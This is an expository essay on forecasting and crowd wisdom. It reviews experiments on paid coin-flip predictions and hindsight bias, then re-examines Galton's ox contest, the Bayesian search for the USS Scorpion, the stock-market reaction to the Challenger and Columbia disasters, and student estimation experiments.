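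### Paying for predictions of coin flips

In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) ran a laboratory version of the stockbroker's swindle. They gave 378 students in Thailand and Singapore tokens to bet on five coin flips, and a correct bet paid double. The students supplied the coins, changed them twice during the game, and took turns flipping them. Each desk had five numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction for one round. A student could pay 10 tokens to open that round's envelope before betting. Anyone who didn't pay could open it for free after the flip and see whether the prediction had been right.

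Like the broker, the researchers split the predictions in half each round, and after four rounds 23 students had seen nothing but correct predictions.

The main analysis excludes 55 students who bought a prediction in the first round, before they had any reason to. Among the others, about 9% of those who had seen one correct prediction bought the next one. That share rose with each further success and reached 43% among those who had seen four out of four, though this is ten people at most, since only 23 students had a perfect run. Only 1% to 4% of students who had seen both right and wrong predictions bought one. After adjusting for other differences between students, Powdthavee and Riyanto estimate that those who had seen only correct predictions were more likely to buy than those who had seen a mixture, by 15 percentage points after two flips, 21 after three and 27 after four.

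Between 72% and 89% of buyers followed the advice, depending on the round. In the last three rounds, buyers bet between 27% and 51% more than non-buyers. Students who did well on a test of probability were about as likely to respond to a streak as those who did badly.

These students were not necessarily irrational. Powdthavee and Riyanto accept that some may have suspected a trick, and even a small suspicion can justify buying. Suppose a student initially sees a 1% chance that the envelopes are always right and a 99% chance that they are useless. After four correct predictions, the 1% should rise to about 14%. Buying the fifth prediction then pays off on average if the student plans to bet more than 72 tokens, and students in Singapore started with 300. After one correct prediction, the student would have to bet more than 500 tokens for buying to pay off. A suspicious student who reasoned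 perfectly would therefore also have bought more as the streak grew.

Most of the Singapore students didn't mention tricks when giving their reasons. Those with perfect streaks typically wrote that past predictions had been correct, or had done better than their own bets. But someone who suspected something without knowing what might write the same. The researchers chose coin flips to make skill impossible, which left a hidden trick as almost the only sensible explanation for a long streak.

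### What reduces these errors

One way to deal with the suspicion is to tell people how the predictions came about. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the experiment in Singapore with 750 students and a preregistered plan. Before the first bet, some students saw a diagram of how the researchers had split the predictions. The researchers also asked some students to donate the 10 tokens to a charity, CARE International, instead of paying for the prediction. These are the shares who took the next prediction after a perfect streak:

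| Group | After three correct predictions | After four correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Paying, no explanation | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Paying, method explained | 12% | 16% |
| Donating, no explanation | 68.4% | 90% |
| Donating, method explained | 31.6% | 45.5% |

The students in the first row behaved much like those in the earlier experiment. The researchers conclude that the explanation worked, because after three correct predictions a streak clearly increased buying among uninformed students but not among informed ones. However, the groups are tiny, and the percentages work out at 6 of 22 students against 3 of 25 after three correct predictions, and 4 of 11 against 2 of 12 after four. When the researchers tested directly whether the explanation weakened the effect of a streak, the difference was not statistically significant in any round. After two correct predictions, informed students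 responded to the streak slightly more than uninformed ones, by 19 points against 16. Explaining the method probably helps, but this experiment is too small to show it.

There is stronger evidence that asking for a donation increased demand after a streak. Students gave more often after seeing more correct predictions. They may enjoy giving to charity, but that alone doesn't explain the increase.

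Warnings about hindsight seem to do very little. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against a flood. Of those who didn't know whether a flood had come, 24% thought so, compared with 57% of those who knew that it had. In a third group, who knew about the flood but were explicitly warned not to be swayed by hindsight, 56% still faulted the city. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. This comparison is weaker evidence, because researchers may have tried their remedies in settings where the bias was already strong.

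Slovic and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that asking people to explain how things could have gone otherwise reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently made the bias worse. People struggled to think of ten, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been bound to happen.

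Writing a forecast down helps only if somebody looks it up afterwards. Fischhoff and Beyth compared their forecasters with 64 students who had made no forecasts and tried to say after the trips what they would have predicted. About two-thirds of these students overestimated the probability they would have given to events they believed had happened. The share was not much higher, at three-quarters, among students who had written forecasts but had to recall them from memory.

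### From students to officials

Most of these participants were students, and they had little to lose. In the 2024 experiment, a prediction cost 20 Singapore cents, and the researchers had supplied the money. Fischhoff's students read about 150 words on a war they had never heard of. Someone choosing a forecasting method for a government has more time, has advisers who may disagree, and can often ask for the whole record. An official may also prefer a method for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

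Because of these differences, the laboratory results could overstate or understate the effect elsewhere. Powdthavee and his co-authors expect streaks to be more persuasive outside the laboratory, where luck and skill are harder to tell apart. That seems likely, but trusting a streak is also more reasonable there, because some forecasters are skilled. The coin-flip experiments show that people can trust a streak even when told that the outcomes are random, but they cannot measure how much people overrate a streak that partly reflects skill.

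Evidence that people misjudge the past also doesn't establish that they act on the misjudgment. Researchers, including Roese and Vohs (2012) in *Hindsight Bias*, have long supposed that the feeling of having known it all along makes people more confident in their next judgment. Silverstein (2025), whose dissertation *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* set out to test the idea, knew of no earlier experiment that had demonstrated it. None of the experiments described here had people choose between forecasting methods after hearing about one method's best results, as an official might after being told about Galton's ox.

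## Galton's ox, the Scorpion search and the Challenger crash re-examined

People have long retold three stories from Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*: the ox, the lost submarine, and the stock market's reaction to the Challenger explosion. Records of all three events exist, so we can compare his versions with what people wrote down, photographed or traded at the time.

### The ox at Plymouth

Surowiecki wrote that the crowd missed the ox's weight by one pound. Wallis found in Francis Galton's papers at University College London that the crowd did better than that. The contest's organiser had written to Galton that the dressed ox weighed 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, which is 1,197 pounds. Galton, who was 85, miscopied this as 1,198 in the draft of his article. The draft gave the median guess as 1,208 and the difference as 11 pounds, which was right for the true weight but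 not for the miscopied one. Before publication, someone tried to make the figures agree by changing the median to 1,207 instead of correcting the weight.

| | As published in 1907 | From Galton's own papers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the dressed ox | 1,198 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Median of 787 guesses | 1,207 lb | 1,208 lb |
| Mean of 787 guesses | 1,197 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Error of the median | 9 lb | 11 lb |
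| Error of the mean | 1 lb | 0 |

The mean was exactly right, but Galton's article didn't mention it. He had argued in *Nature* a week earlier that the median was the right way to represent a crowd's judgment, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He also disliked how much extreme guesses influence the mean. A reader named Hooker then estimated the mean from Galton's summary table and wrote in to point out that it was much closer to the true weight than the median. Galton replied with the exact mean but still preferred the median, and he gave only the median in his memoirs a year later.

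Galton's preference for the median is the closest this contest has to a rule chosen in advance, and the median was 11 pounds off. The mean became the headline result after people knew it was closer. If the median had been closer, a writer could have reported it instead and cited Galton's authority. The choice affects only whether the crowd's estimate can be called perfect. An error of 11 pounds is less than 1% of the ox's weight, so the crowd did well by either measure.

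The exact hit also involved some luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically miss the true weight by about 2.2 pounds, even if the crowd had no tendency to guess high or low. The mean would be right to the nearest pound a little less than one time in five.

This crowd leaned towards guessing too high. The true weight was the 353rd guess in order of size, so 352 people guessed too low and 434 too high. If each person had been equally likely to err in either direction, a split that uneven would come up only about 0.4% of the time. The mean was right because the people who guessed too low tended to miss by more, so their large errors cancelled the smaller errors of the majority, which need not happen in another crowd. Wallis notes that trimming the extreme guesses from both ends, a common way to protect an average from outliers,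 makes the estimate worse here, moving it from 1,197 towards 1,208.

The individual entrants were good too. Half of them guessed between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, which is from 35 pounds too low to 39 too high, or roughly 3% either way. Exactly one person wrote down 1,197, so the crowd's mean tied with the best entrant. Galton wrote that the entrants included butchers and farmers, "some of whom were highly expert in judging the weight of cattle", and that the sixpenny fee kept jokers out. In his memoirs, which Overcoming Bias quotes at length, he cautioned that people practised in judging weights made up a larger share of this crowd than people versed in politics make up of an ordinary electorate. Averaging cut a typical error of about 3% to 1% or less among people who mostly knew what they were doing. That is a real gain, but it can't show what averaging does for people who don't know the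 subject, which is what readers usually take from the story. (Experiments in which people guess the contents of a jar are a better test of that.)

### An accusation and an apology

In 2007 the economists David Levy and Sandra Peart accused Surowiecki of getting Galton wrong. They wrote that Galton had used the median and never calculated a mean. According to them, the statistician Karl Pearson had calculated the mean in 1924, Surowiecki had attributed Pearson's number to Galton, and several academic authors had then repeated the attribution. Their paper was about how experts pass on false information, and they asked whether someone had changed the story deliberately. The economist Robin Hanson reported the charge on Overcoming Bias under the title "Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?". Another economist, Bryan Caplan, who had used the ox story in a book, repeated the charge on Bet On It in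 *Surowiecki's Levy and Peart's Mistake*.

Surowiecki answered that Galton's letter giving the mean was in *Nature* for 28 March 1907, and that his footnotes cited it. Levy and Peart admitted that they hadn't checked the reference. They took the paper down and apologised, Levy a second time on his own behalf, and Caplan apologised as well. (Pearson seems to have missed the letter too. Wallis quotes him saying that he got the mean "after some labour", 17 years after Galton had published it.)

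Levy and Peart still defended a narrower claim, that Galton argued for the median both before and after he reported the mean, and that readers who know the story only through Surowiecki won't learn this. Surowiecki called Galton's preference irrelevant to his argument because it didn't change the mean. He was right about the facts and had good reason to be angry. But the preference does matter to whether anyone had chosen the winning rule beforehand, and Levy and Peart's accusation obscured their valid point about this. Both sides also used incorrect figures for the ox's weight (1,198 pounds) and the median guess (1,207 pounds).

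### The search for the Scorpion

The USS Scorpion, a nuclear submarine, disappeared in May 1968 on its way home to Virginia. Wisdom of Crowds' *Introduction, Part V*, a blog post, reprints Surowiecki's account, which draws on the book *Blind Man's Bluff* by Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew. John Craven, who led the navy's analysis, wrote several scenarios for what had gone wrong, then asked mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage men to bet bottles of Chivas Regal on how likely each one was and on details such as how steeply the submarine sank. He combined the bets using Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, and got a location that no member of the group had picked. Five months after the disappearance, a ship found the wreck 220 yards from that location. Surowiecki adds that the group had almost no evidence to go on, and says of the facts no single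 member knew that "the group as a whole knew them all".

The mathematicians Richardson and Stone published their own account three years after the event. *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* (1971) describes a probability map built from nine scenarios, each weighted by its credibility. They used Monte Carlo simulation. For each scenario, a computer repeatedly drew random values for unknown quantities such as speed, heading and rate of sinking, and recorded where the imaginary submarine came to rest. The share of resting places that fell in a grid square gave its probability under that scenario, and the map showed the weighted average over all nine.

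Averaging scenarios can put a square first even if nobody favored it. Suppose two equally credible scenarios cover three squares. One gives them probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, and the other gives them 15%, 40% and 45%. The middle square is second in both scenarios, but it has the highest average, at 40% compared with 30% for each of the others. Surowiecki was right to find this interesting, but it follows from arithmetic and doesn't require the group to have known more than its members did.

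Richardson and Stone report that the wreck lay within 260 yards of the most likely square. Surowiecki gives 220 yards and *Search Theory* (2017), a profile of Lawrence Stone published by the operations research society INFORMS, gives 200, but the differences don't matter much. If the wreck could have been anywhere in the circle 20 miles wide that Surowiecki describes, a point chosen at random would fall within 260 yards of it about once in 4,600 tries, or about once in 190 if the distance is measured from the edge of a square a mile across. A hit this precise is hard to put down to luck, even after allowing for the other searches that nobody talks about, whereas one success on a yes/no question is weak evidence for a method.

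The records give less support to the idea of a crowd that knew almost nothing. Richardson and Stone write only that others had "postulated" the scenarios and weights. According to the INFORMS profile, Craven and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, described the scenarios to the two mathematicians at a meeting. There may also have been a wider group and a wager, but the published accounts of the mathematics don't depend on either.

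Sound recordings narrowed the *Scorpion* search to a circle 20 miles wide. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion (SSN-589)*, the submarine last reported its position about 50 miles south of the Azores, and the wreck lay about 400 miles southwest of them, so polling specialists could not have produced that circle from the last report alone. Hydrophones, which are underwater microphones, had recorded noises in the Canary Islands and off Newfoundland that analysts took to be the submarine breaking up, and comparing the arrival times gave a rough position. The experts' scenarios then refined the estimate within the circle.

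### A good map and a slow search

The navy's ship Mizar left Norfolk on 2 June 1968 and found the wreck of the Scorpion on 28 October. That the search took nearly five months is a reason to question how good the map was.

Walter Brundage, who was on the Naval Research Laboratory team that ran the equipment on the Mizar, reprints the laboratory's 1968 account of the work in *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search ERA* (Brundage, 1988). The ship towed a sled of instruments about 30 feet above the sea floor at one knot, photographing a patch 100 feet across every 30 seconds. The team took 119,000 photographs and covered 12 square miles, about 4% of a circle 20 miles wide. Early on, one picture showed a bent piece of sheet metal, and the magnetometer picked up a signal nearby that resembled a man-made object. No one could say whether the metal came from the Scorpion, so the ship went to look elsewhere.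 After months without success, the searchers returned to where they had seen the metal and found the hull within a few days.

Brundage concluded that the analysts gave the fragment too little weight and that "five months were wasted". That is slightly too harsh, since the whole search took less than five months and the fragment turned up only after some of it had passed. He was also writing twenty years later, when the wreck's location was known. As far as the analysts could tell in the summer of 1968, a piece of sheet metal on the Atlantic floor might have come from any ship. How much the fragment should have changed their probability map depends on a judgment of how much more likely such a fragment was to turn up near the wreck than elsewhere. If it was ten times as likely, a square with a 5% chance of holding the wreck should have risen to about 34%. If it was only twice as likely, the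 square should have risen to about 10%.

A good map could also go wrong if the analysts overestimated how well the search instruments worked. As the search went on, Richardson and Stone calculated for each square the probability that the searchers would already have found the wreck if it had been there. They used these figures to lower the probability of squares the ship had searched in vain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right square starts at 10%, and the ship searches it and misses the wreck. If the instruments have a 30% chance of detecting a wreck, the square should fall only to about 7%. If the analysts believe the chance is 90%, it falls to about 1%, and the ship moves on to squares that are actually less likely. Stone, who spent seven weeks aboard, recalls in the INFORMS profile that the side-looking sonar was poor, that the crew had trouble navigating the sled, and that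 only the camera worked well, at short range. The instruments were certainly capable of missing a submarine, but there is no telling how far off the real estimates were.

The map and the search should therefore be judged separately. The map was nearly right from the start, but the search that used it was slow, and it ended when the crew went back to a clue they had photographed months before. Since the wreck lay close to both the fragment and the most likely square, the map may well have led the ship to the right area in the first place, but its precision wasn't the reason the ship returned.

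### Other Bayesian searches

Nobody seems to have published a complete list of searches planned this way, including failures. A partial list can be compiled, and the successes in it are real but uneven.

In 1966, two years before the Scorpion was lost, Richardson had used similar calculations in the search for a hydrogen bomb that fell into the sea off Palomares, Spain. The submersible Alvin found the bomb near where a Spanish fisherman had reported seeing it fall, a short distance outside the area the Mizar was searching. The Mizar team later found Alvin itself, which sank in 1968 at a spot its operators had surveyed before leaving, and the French submarine Eurydice in 1970. The following month the team took 52,100 photographs in search of another French submarine, the Minerve, which wasn't found until 2019.

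Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. After two years of unsuccessful searching, the French investigators asked Stone and his colleagues for a map that took account of everything known, including the areas already searched. The next search found the wreckage within a week. This is probably the best case for the method, because other approaches had failed. The earlier failures also helped, since each gave the analysts evidence about where the aircraft wasn't. But one of them misled people in the way described above. Ships had listened for the aircraft's locator beacons near the crash site in 2009 and heard nothing, which counted against that area unless the beacons had failed.

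After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished in March 2014, scientists built a Bayesian map of its likely location from its exchanges with a satellite. Searchers had covered 120,000 square kilometres of the Indian Ocean by January 2017 without finding the aircraft, and a private company searched a further area almost as large in 2018, also without success. These failures count against the map but don't refute the method. Even with a perfectly calibrated map, a search that covers 80% of the probability will fail one time in five. Researchers would need a complete record of a few dozen searches to tell bad luck from overconfidence.

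Routine use would be a better source of such evidence than famous wrecks. The US Coast Guard has planned searches for missing people and boats with software of this kind since the 1970s. For a time around 1980, the US Navy used both a manual system and a new computer system to plan aircraft patrols hunting submarines in the Pacific. Stone's team compared the two and found that searches planned with the program were about twice as likely to detect the submarine. The team had built the program itself, and the INFORMS profile doesn't give the number of patrols. But unlike the Scorpion story, this comparison covers two methods over a series of attempts, so it is better evidence that this sort of planning helps. It is evidence about combining models, sensors and past failures, and is of little help in deciding whether to ask a crowd.

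### Four stocks on 28 January 1986

Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, 73 seconds after launch. Wisdom of Crowds' *Chapter One, Part II* (2009) reprints Surowiecki's account of the next few minutes, when investors began selling shares in the four main contractors. Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel booster rockets, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, Rockwell made the shuttle and its engines, and Lockheed ran ground support. Thiokol's shares fell the most. Months later, a presidential commission found that the O-ring seals in Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold. Surowiecki concluded that "the market was right".

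He relied on a study by two finance professors, later published as *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003). Over the whole day Thiokol fell 11.86%, more than six times the normal daily variation in its price. Lockheed fell 2.14%, Rockwell 2.48% and Martin Marietta 3.25%, none far outside the ordinary. Thiokol's shares stayed down over the next two months, while the other three matched or beat the market.

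Maloney and Mulherin go further and argue that traders had picked out the guilty firm within minutes. Their own price data make this doubtful. These are the falls from each stock's price at 11:30, except in the last row, which gives the fall from the previous day's close:

| Time | Morton Thiokol | Lockheed | Martin Marietta | Rockwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | Trading halted | 5.8% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
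| 12:36 p.m. | 6.0% | 4.8% | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| 1:00 p.m. | 7.7% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| End of day | 11.9% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

When Thiokol's shares resumed trading at 12:36, nearly an hour after the explosion, those of Martin Marietta, which made the fuel tank, had fallen further. At one o'clock the two were a percentage point apart. Someone looking only at prices then might have suspected the tank. The gap opened during the afternoon, as Thiokol kept falling and the other shuttle contractors recovered.

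The claim that the market singled out Thiokol "within minutes" rests on the trading halt. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in Thiokol at 11:52 because sellers far outnumbered buyers, while the other three stocks kept trading as they fell. Maloney and Mulherin read this as a sign that traders already distrusted Thiokol in particular. They may be right, but only about 100,000 Thiokol shares changed hands on an ordinary day, compared with 200,000 to 350,000 for each of the others, and a rush of sellers will overwhelm a thin market sooner.

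Comparing the market with the commission, which worked for four months, also overstates the traders' lead, because the likely cause was public much sooner. The day after the explosion, the *New York Times* headline mentioned fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which would have pointed to Martin Marietta, while the *Chicago Sun-Times* reported the fall in Thiokol's shares and speculation about the boosters. By 3 February both the *Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* were reporting that suspicion had settled on the boosters, and on 11 February the physicist Richard Feynman showed the commission that the O-ring material loses its resilience in the cold. The market was less than a week ahead of the press, though on the first day it singled out a more likely culprit than the *Times* did.

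### Guilt or exposure

A stock can fall after an accident even if nobody blames the company. The shuttle fleet was going to be grounded whoever was at fault, and a firm that depended heavily on it would lose more. The Australian economist John Quiggin raised this objection in *Crowds and market caps* (John Q, 2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He pointed out that Thiokol was a rocket specialist, while the other three were large, diversified companies. Surowiecki replied in the comments that he had mentioned the possibility in his book, and that Thiokol was really a small conglomerate that also made salt, chemicals and car airbags.

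Maloney and Mulherin examined whether Thiokol's shares fell further than the others' only because the company relied more on NASA. They took the percentage of each company's sales that went to NASA from *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Frederick, Blose and colleagues, 1996): 18.23% for Thiokol, 11.86% for Rockwell, 10.95% for Martin Marietta and 8.53% for Lockheed. Thiokol therefore depended on NASA nearly twice as much as the others did on average. If investors had been concerned only about lost business, its shares should have fallen about 4.5% when the others fell between 2% and 3%, but they fell almost 12%. On this view, the rest of the fall came from investors blaming Thiokol for the crash.

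This is a good reply, but it assumes that a dollar of NASA sales was worth the same to every company. Shareholders care about profit, now and later. Thiokol's NASA work would have had to be worth about two and a half times as much per dollar of sales as the other companies' to explain the whole fall. Neither side produced figures that settle whether it was.

*efficient markets and challenger* (2016), a post by Jason Smith on the blog Information Transfer Economics, takes a different approach. Smith notes that Thiokol was smaller as well as less diversified, so the same dollar loss would cut its share price by a larger percentage, though he couldn't find the companies' market values to check. Instead he fits a model in which one shock hits all four companies and each responds in proportion to how fast its share price had been growing. Thiokol's had risen an average of 0.21% a day over the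 previous three months, three times Lockheed's 0.07%, so under this model it should react much more strongly. Compared with his simulations, the actual prices look unremarkable.

The model is weaker than the objection it supports. Thiokol's price normally moved by 1.86% a day, so an average over about 63 trading days is uncertain by about 0.23 percentage points, which is more than the 0.21% Smith relies on. Even if the growth rates are accurate, a shock that lowered Lockheed's price by 2.1% would lower Thiokol's by about 6.4%, and the rest of Thiokol's fall would have to be due to chance.

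Maloney and Mulherin also add up what the disaster eventually cost Thiokol: $7 million in settlements, a $10 million penalty, about $40 million in profit forgone on repair work, and $150 million in profit forgone on a booster contract for which it chose not to bid in 1988. The total is close to the $200 million that its shares lost on the first day, so they think the market's estimate was about right, although several brokerages called the fall an overreaction at the time. But the booster contract makes up nearly three quarters of the total, and its figure assumes a 10% profit rate and isn't discounted for the delay. Maloney and Mulherin also knew the figure they were hoping to match, and could hardly avoid being influenced by it when they decided what to count.

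### Who knew?

If traders did identify Thiokol, somebody must have brought the information to the market. Many people had it. Thiokol engineers had recommended on the morning of the launch that NASA postpone it because of the cold, and three months earlier the company had asked outside experts at a meeting for help with the seals.

Maloney and Mulherin looked for these people in the trading records and couldn't find them. Thiokol's insiders reported no sales that day, although junior engineers didn't have to report theirs. The sellers of the 52,500 shares traded between the explosion and the halt avoided losses of about $114,000 at most. Someone who knew that the other three companies weren't at fault could have bought their shares as they fell, but selling them at the end of the day would have made a profit of only 0.53%, while the Dow Jones index rose 1.13%. The two professors say they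 can't tell how the information reached the price.

In the comments on Quiggin's post, one commenter quoted a man who remembered reading on an online bulletin board, about 20 minutes after the explosion, that experts suspected the O-rings. Another commenter searched the surviving Usenet archive for those days and found no message that linked O-rings or Thiokol to Challenger. The man was recalling this 17 years later, when the role of the O-rings was widely known, so his memory is weak evidence without the messages.

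A third commenter suggested that traders simply blamed the biggest and most fiery part of the shuttle, which would have taken no inside knowledge. There were only four suspects, so even a blind guess would have been right a quarter of the time.

### The same test on Columbia

Seventeen years later, on Saturday 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. The markets opened again on Monday. The company that now made the boosters was Alliant Techsystems, which had bought Thiokol's rocket business. An Associated Press report on KSL, a Utah news site, gave that day's falls and the share of each firm's revenue that came from the shuttle or from NASA. Here they are beside the Challenger figures:

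| Accident | Company | Share of sales from NASA or the shuttle | Fall on first day | Made the part that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Morton Thiokol | 18% | 11.9% | Yes |
| Challenger | Rockwell | 12% | 2.5% | No |
| Challenger | Martin Marietta | 11% | 3.3% | No |
| Challenger | Lockheed | 9% | 2.1% | No |
| Columbia | Alliant Techsystems | 18% | 11.7% | No |
| Columbia | Boeing | 4% | 1.5% | No |
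| Columbia | Lockheed Martin | 3% | 2.9% | Yes |

The cause of the Columbia accident was foam insulation that came off the external fuel tank, which Lockheed Martin made. Yet the booster company's stock fell by almost exactly as much as it had in 1986, even though traders had had a weekend to think and investigators were already looking at the foam.

*DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) quotes the journalist Daniel Gross, who thought traders had remembered the O-rings and punished Alliant for them. In his exchange with Quiggin's commenters, Surowiecki agreed that the market had made the "absolutely wrong call" and attributed the error to herding.

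This may be unfair to the traders, who perhaps weren't trying to work out who was to blame that Monday. Maloney and Mulherin's own exposure test, applied to Columbia, suggests they may have been reacting to lost business. Boeing and Lockheed Martin got about 3.3% of their sales from this work and fell 2.2% on average. Alliant got 18% of its sales from it, so lost business alone predicts a fall of about 12%, which is what happened. *Shuttle disaster affects aerospace stocks* (2003) reports that an investment bank had downgraded Alliant over the consequences of the accident, which also fits.

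But then the fall in the same company's shares can't by itself count as a correct verdict on Challenger. If big falls in these shares show which company traders blamed, traders were right once and wrong once. If the falls mainly reflect lost business, they don't show whom traders blamed in either case. The one fact from 1986 that lost business doesn't easily explain is that the other three stocks recovered in the afternoon while Thiokol kept falling. That is some evidence that traders had learned something about Thiokol, but much weaker evidence than the story implies.

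Two accidents are a small sample. Maloney and Mulherin mention a 1989 study of airline crashes, which found that share prices reacted differently depending on whether the airline was at fault. A set of crashes is better evidence than one shuttle, though investors face an easier question when only one airline has crashed and the news soon suggests whether the pilot or the weather was responsible. Economists also like to tell the story of Armen Alchian, who in the 1950s identified the secret metal in the hydrogen bomb by watching the share prices of companies that might supply it. According to Newhard (2014), Alchian's paper was suppressed and is now lost, so no one can check how many metals and companies he looked at or how clear the result was.

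### Stories as illustrations

Surowiecki says he used these cases to illustrate an idea, which is a better defence than his critics usually allow. His book also includes the Columbia case as an example of failure. He told Quiggin's readers that a group can't be smart unless its members have some information between them, and that he never believed markets could create knowledge out of nothing. One case is enough to show that something can happen, and the ox is about as clear an example of errors cancelling out as a writer could find.

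The Scorpion search and the Challenger crash are less suitable examples, because it isn't clear that they involved pooling scattered opinions. Craven's map relied heavily on hydrophones and a few specialists who knew submarines very well. Thiokol's shares might have moved because a handful of people knew about the O-rings, because traders made a crude guess about rockets, or because they calculated the effect of lost contracts, and only some of these explanations involve pooling.

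The Policy Analysis Market was a 2003 Pentagon plan to let people bet on events in the Middle East so that intelligence agencies could read the prices. In weighing the plan, Looney described the Challenger study as an example of what markets can discover and the Columbia episode as a reason to be careful. Neither case showed how well a market would forecast a change of government in Syria. The Pentagon cancelled the plan a day after announcing it, before anyone had traded a contract.

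## Crowd accuracy when every estimate is counted

Galton's ox-weighing contest tested only one crowd. To learn how accurate crowds usually are, researchers have to ask many of them, keep every estimate and score them all. They have now done this with students, economists and forecasting software. Some of what people admire in crowds is true of any set of numbers, so a little algebra makes the results easier to judge.

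### What averaging guarantees

Suppose three people guess the number of sweets in a jar. They say 70, 100 and 160, which average 110, and the jar holds 120. The average misses by 10, so its squared error is 100. The three people miss by 50, 20 and 40, and the average of their squared errors is 1,500. The variance of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from 110, is 1,400. These figures fit together exactly:

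squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

100 = 1,500 − 1,400

This is the diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page set out in his 2007 book *The Difference*. It holds for any estimates and any true value. Each person's error is their distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth. When we square that sum and average it over everyone, the cross terms cancel, because distances from an average add up to zero. That leaves the variance plus the squared error of the average. A mean forecast's advantage on Brier scores follows from the same identity, with an outcome of 0 or 1 as the true value.

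Here are the same three guesses with different numbers of sweets in the jar:

| Sweets in the jar | Errors of the three guesses | Error of the average | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50, 20, 40 | 10 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 170 | 100, 70, 10 | 60 | 5,000 | 1,400 | 3,600 |
| 85 | 15, 15, 75 | 25 | 2,025 | 1,400 | 625 |

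The average has the same 1,400-point advantage whether it is nearly right or far off. With 85 sweets in the jar, two of the three people do better than the average. So the theorem guarantees that the average's expected squared error is no higher than that of a member picked at random, but not that the average is accurate or that it beats most of the people in the crowd.

The theorem doesn't imply that a more varied crowd will make smaller errors, although some people read it that way. Changing the variance also changes the individual errors, as Nobre and Fontanari (2020) point out in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*. In the example of the jar of 120, changing the guess of 160 to 190 raises the variance to 2,600 and makes the average exactly right. Changing the guess of 70 to 40 instead raises the variance to 2,400 but doubles the error of the average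 to 20.

### Four tasks for students

Nobre and Fontanari also ran three experiments with science and engineering students. In one, 105 students guessed how many candies a jar held, and the closest won the jar. In the others, 139 students guessed the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book, with no prize. *Wisdom of crowds: much ado about nothing* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) adds a fourth task, guessing the weight of a bag of beans. The "typical individual error" in this table is the square root of the average squared error, calculated from the variances in the two papers.

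| Task | People | True value | Average guess | Error of the average | Typical individual error | Share of people the average beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper strip | 139 | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 16% | 85% |
| Bag of beans | 97 | 1.75 kg | 1.91 kg | 9.1% | 44% | 84% |
| Jar of candies | 105 | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 38% | 70% |
| Pages in a book | 139 | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 38% | 63% |

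Averaging helped a lot with the strip but little with the book, even though the same students guessed both. Reia and Fontanari think the strip was easy because it was almost exactly as long as a hand span, a unit the students probably knew. They suggest that students may no longer handle enough printed books to judge their length.

In the jelly bean experiment that people usually hear about, the crowd was much more accurate. In the 1980s the finance professor Jack Treynor showed 56 students a jar of 850 jelly beans. According to Shermer (2004) in *Common Sense*, their average guess was 871, about 2.5% too high, and only one student came closer. Nobre and Fontanari conclude that the high accuracy of crowds is "most likely an artifice of selective attention or cherry picking".

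Their experiments don't test that directly. Four tasks at one university show that a crowd's accuracy varies widely and that an error of 2.5% is far from guaranteed. To show that people have picked out the good results, one would need to know how many teachers have passed a jar around a classroom and never reported the result. But Treynor's experiment contains a small example of selective reporting. According to Gary Smith (2020) in Mind Matters, after the students had guessed, Treynor advised them to allow for the air space at the top of the jar and for the plastic being thinner than glass would be. The average rose to 979.2, which was 15% too high. Shermer reports only the first average, 871.

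Critics select cases too. Smith's own article supports its claim that crowds are often foolish with Beanie Babies, the dot-com bubble and the 1941 Oscar for *How Green Was My Valley*, which beat *Citizen Kane*. Such a list gives no basis for estimating how often crowds are wrong.

### Errors that everyone shares

Treynor wrote that his advice seemed "to have caused some shared error to creep into the estimates". (He had no second group that guessed twice without advice, so some of the rise could have come from second thoughts.) Shared error limits what averaging can do. Suppose each person's error has a part b that everyone has in common and a personal part with standard deviation s, which varies independently from person to person. The expected squared error of the average of n people is then

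b² + s²/n.

A bigger crowd shrinks only the part of the average's error that comes from personal errors. If personal errors are typically 40% and there is no shared error, the average of 100 people will typically be off by 4%, and the average of 1,000 people by 1.3%. With a shared error of 15%, the figures are 15.5% and 15.1%.

This explains an odd result in the candy experiment. Nobre and Fontanari drew thousands of random groups from the 105 students and counted how often a group's average came within 5% of the true number. Groups of five did so most often, 14% of the time, and groups of 20 or more did so less often than a single student. The whole crowd's average was 16.5% too low, so a large group's average was almost always close to that low figure, while a small group's could land near the true number by luck. Small groups also strayed further in the wrong direction, so this result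 isn't a reason to ask only five people. With the paper strip, where the students shared almost no error, the chance of a very accurate average rose steadily with group size.

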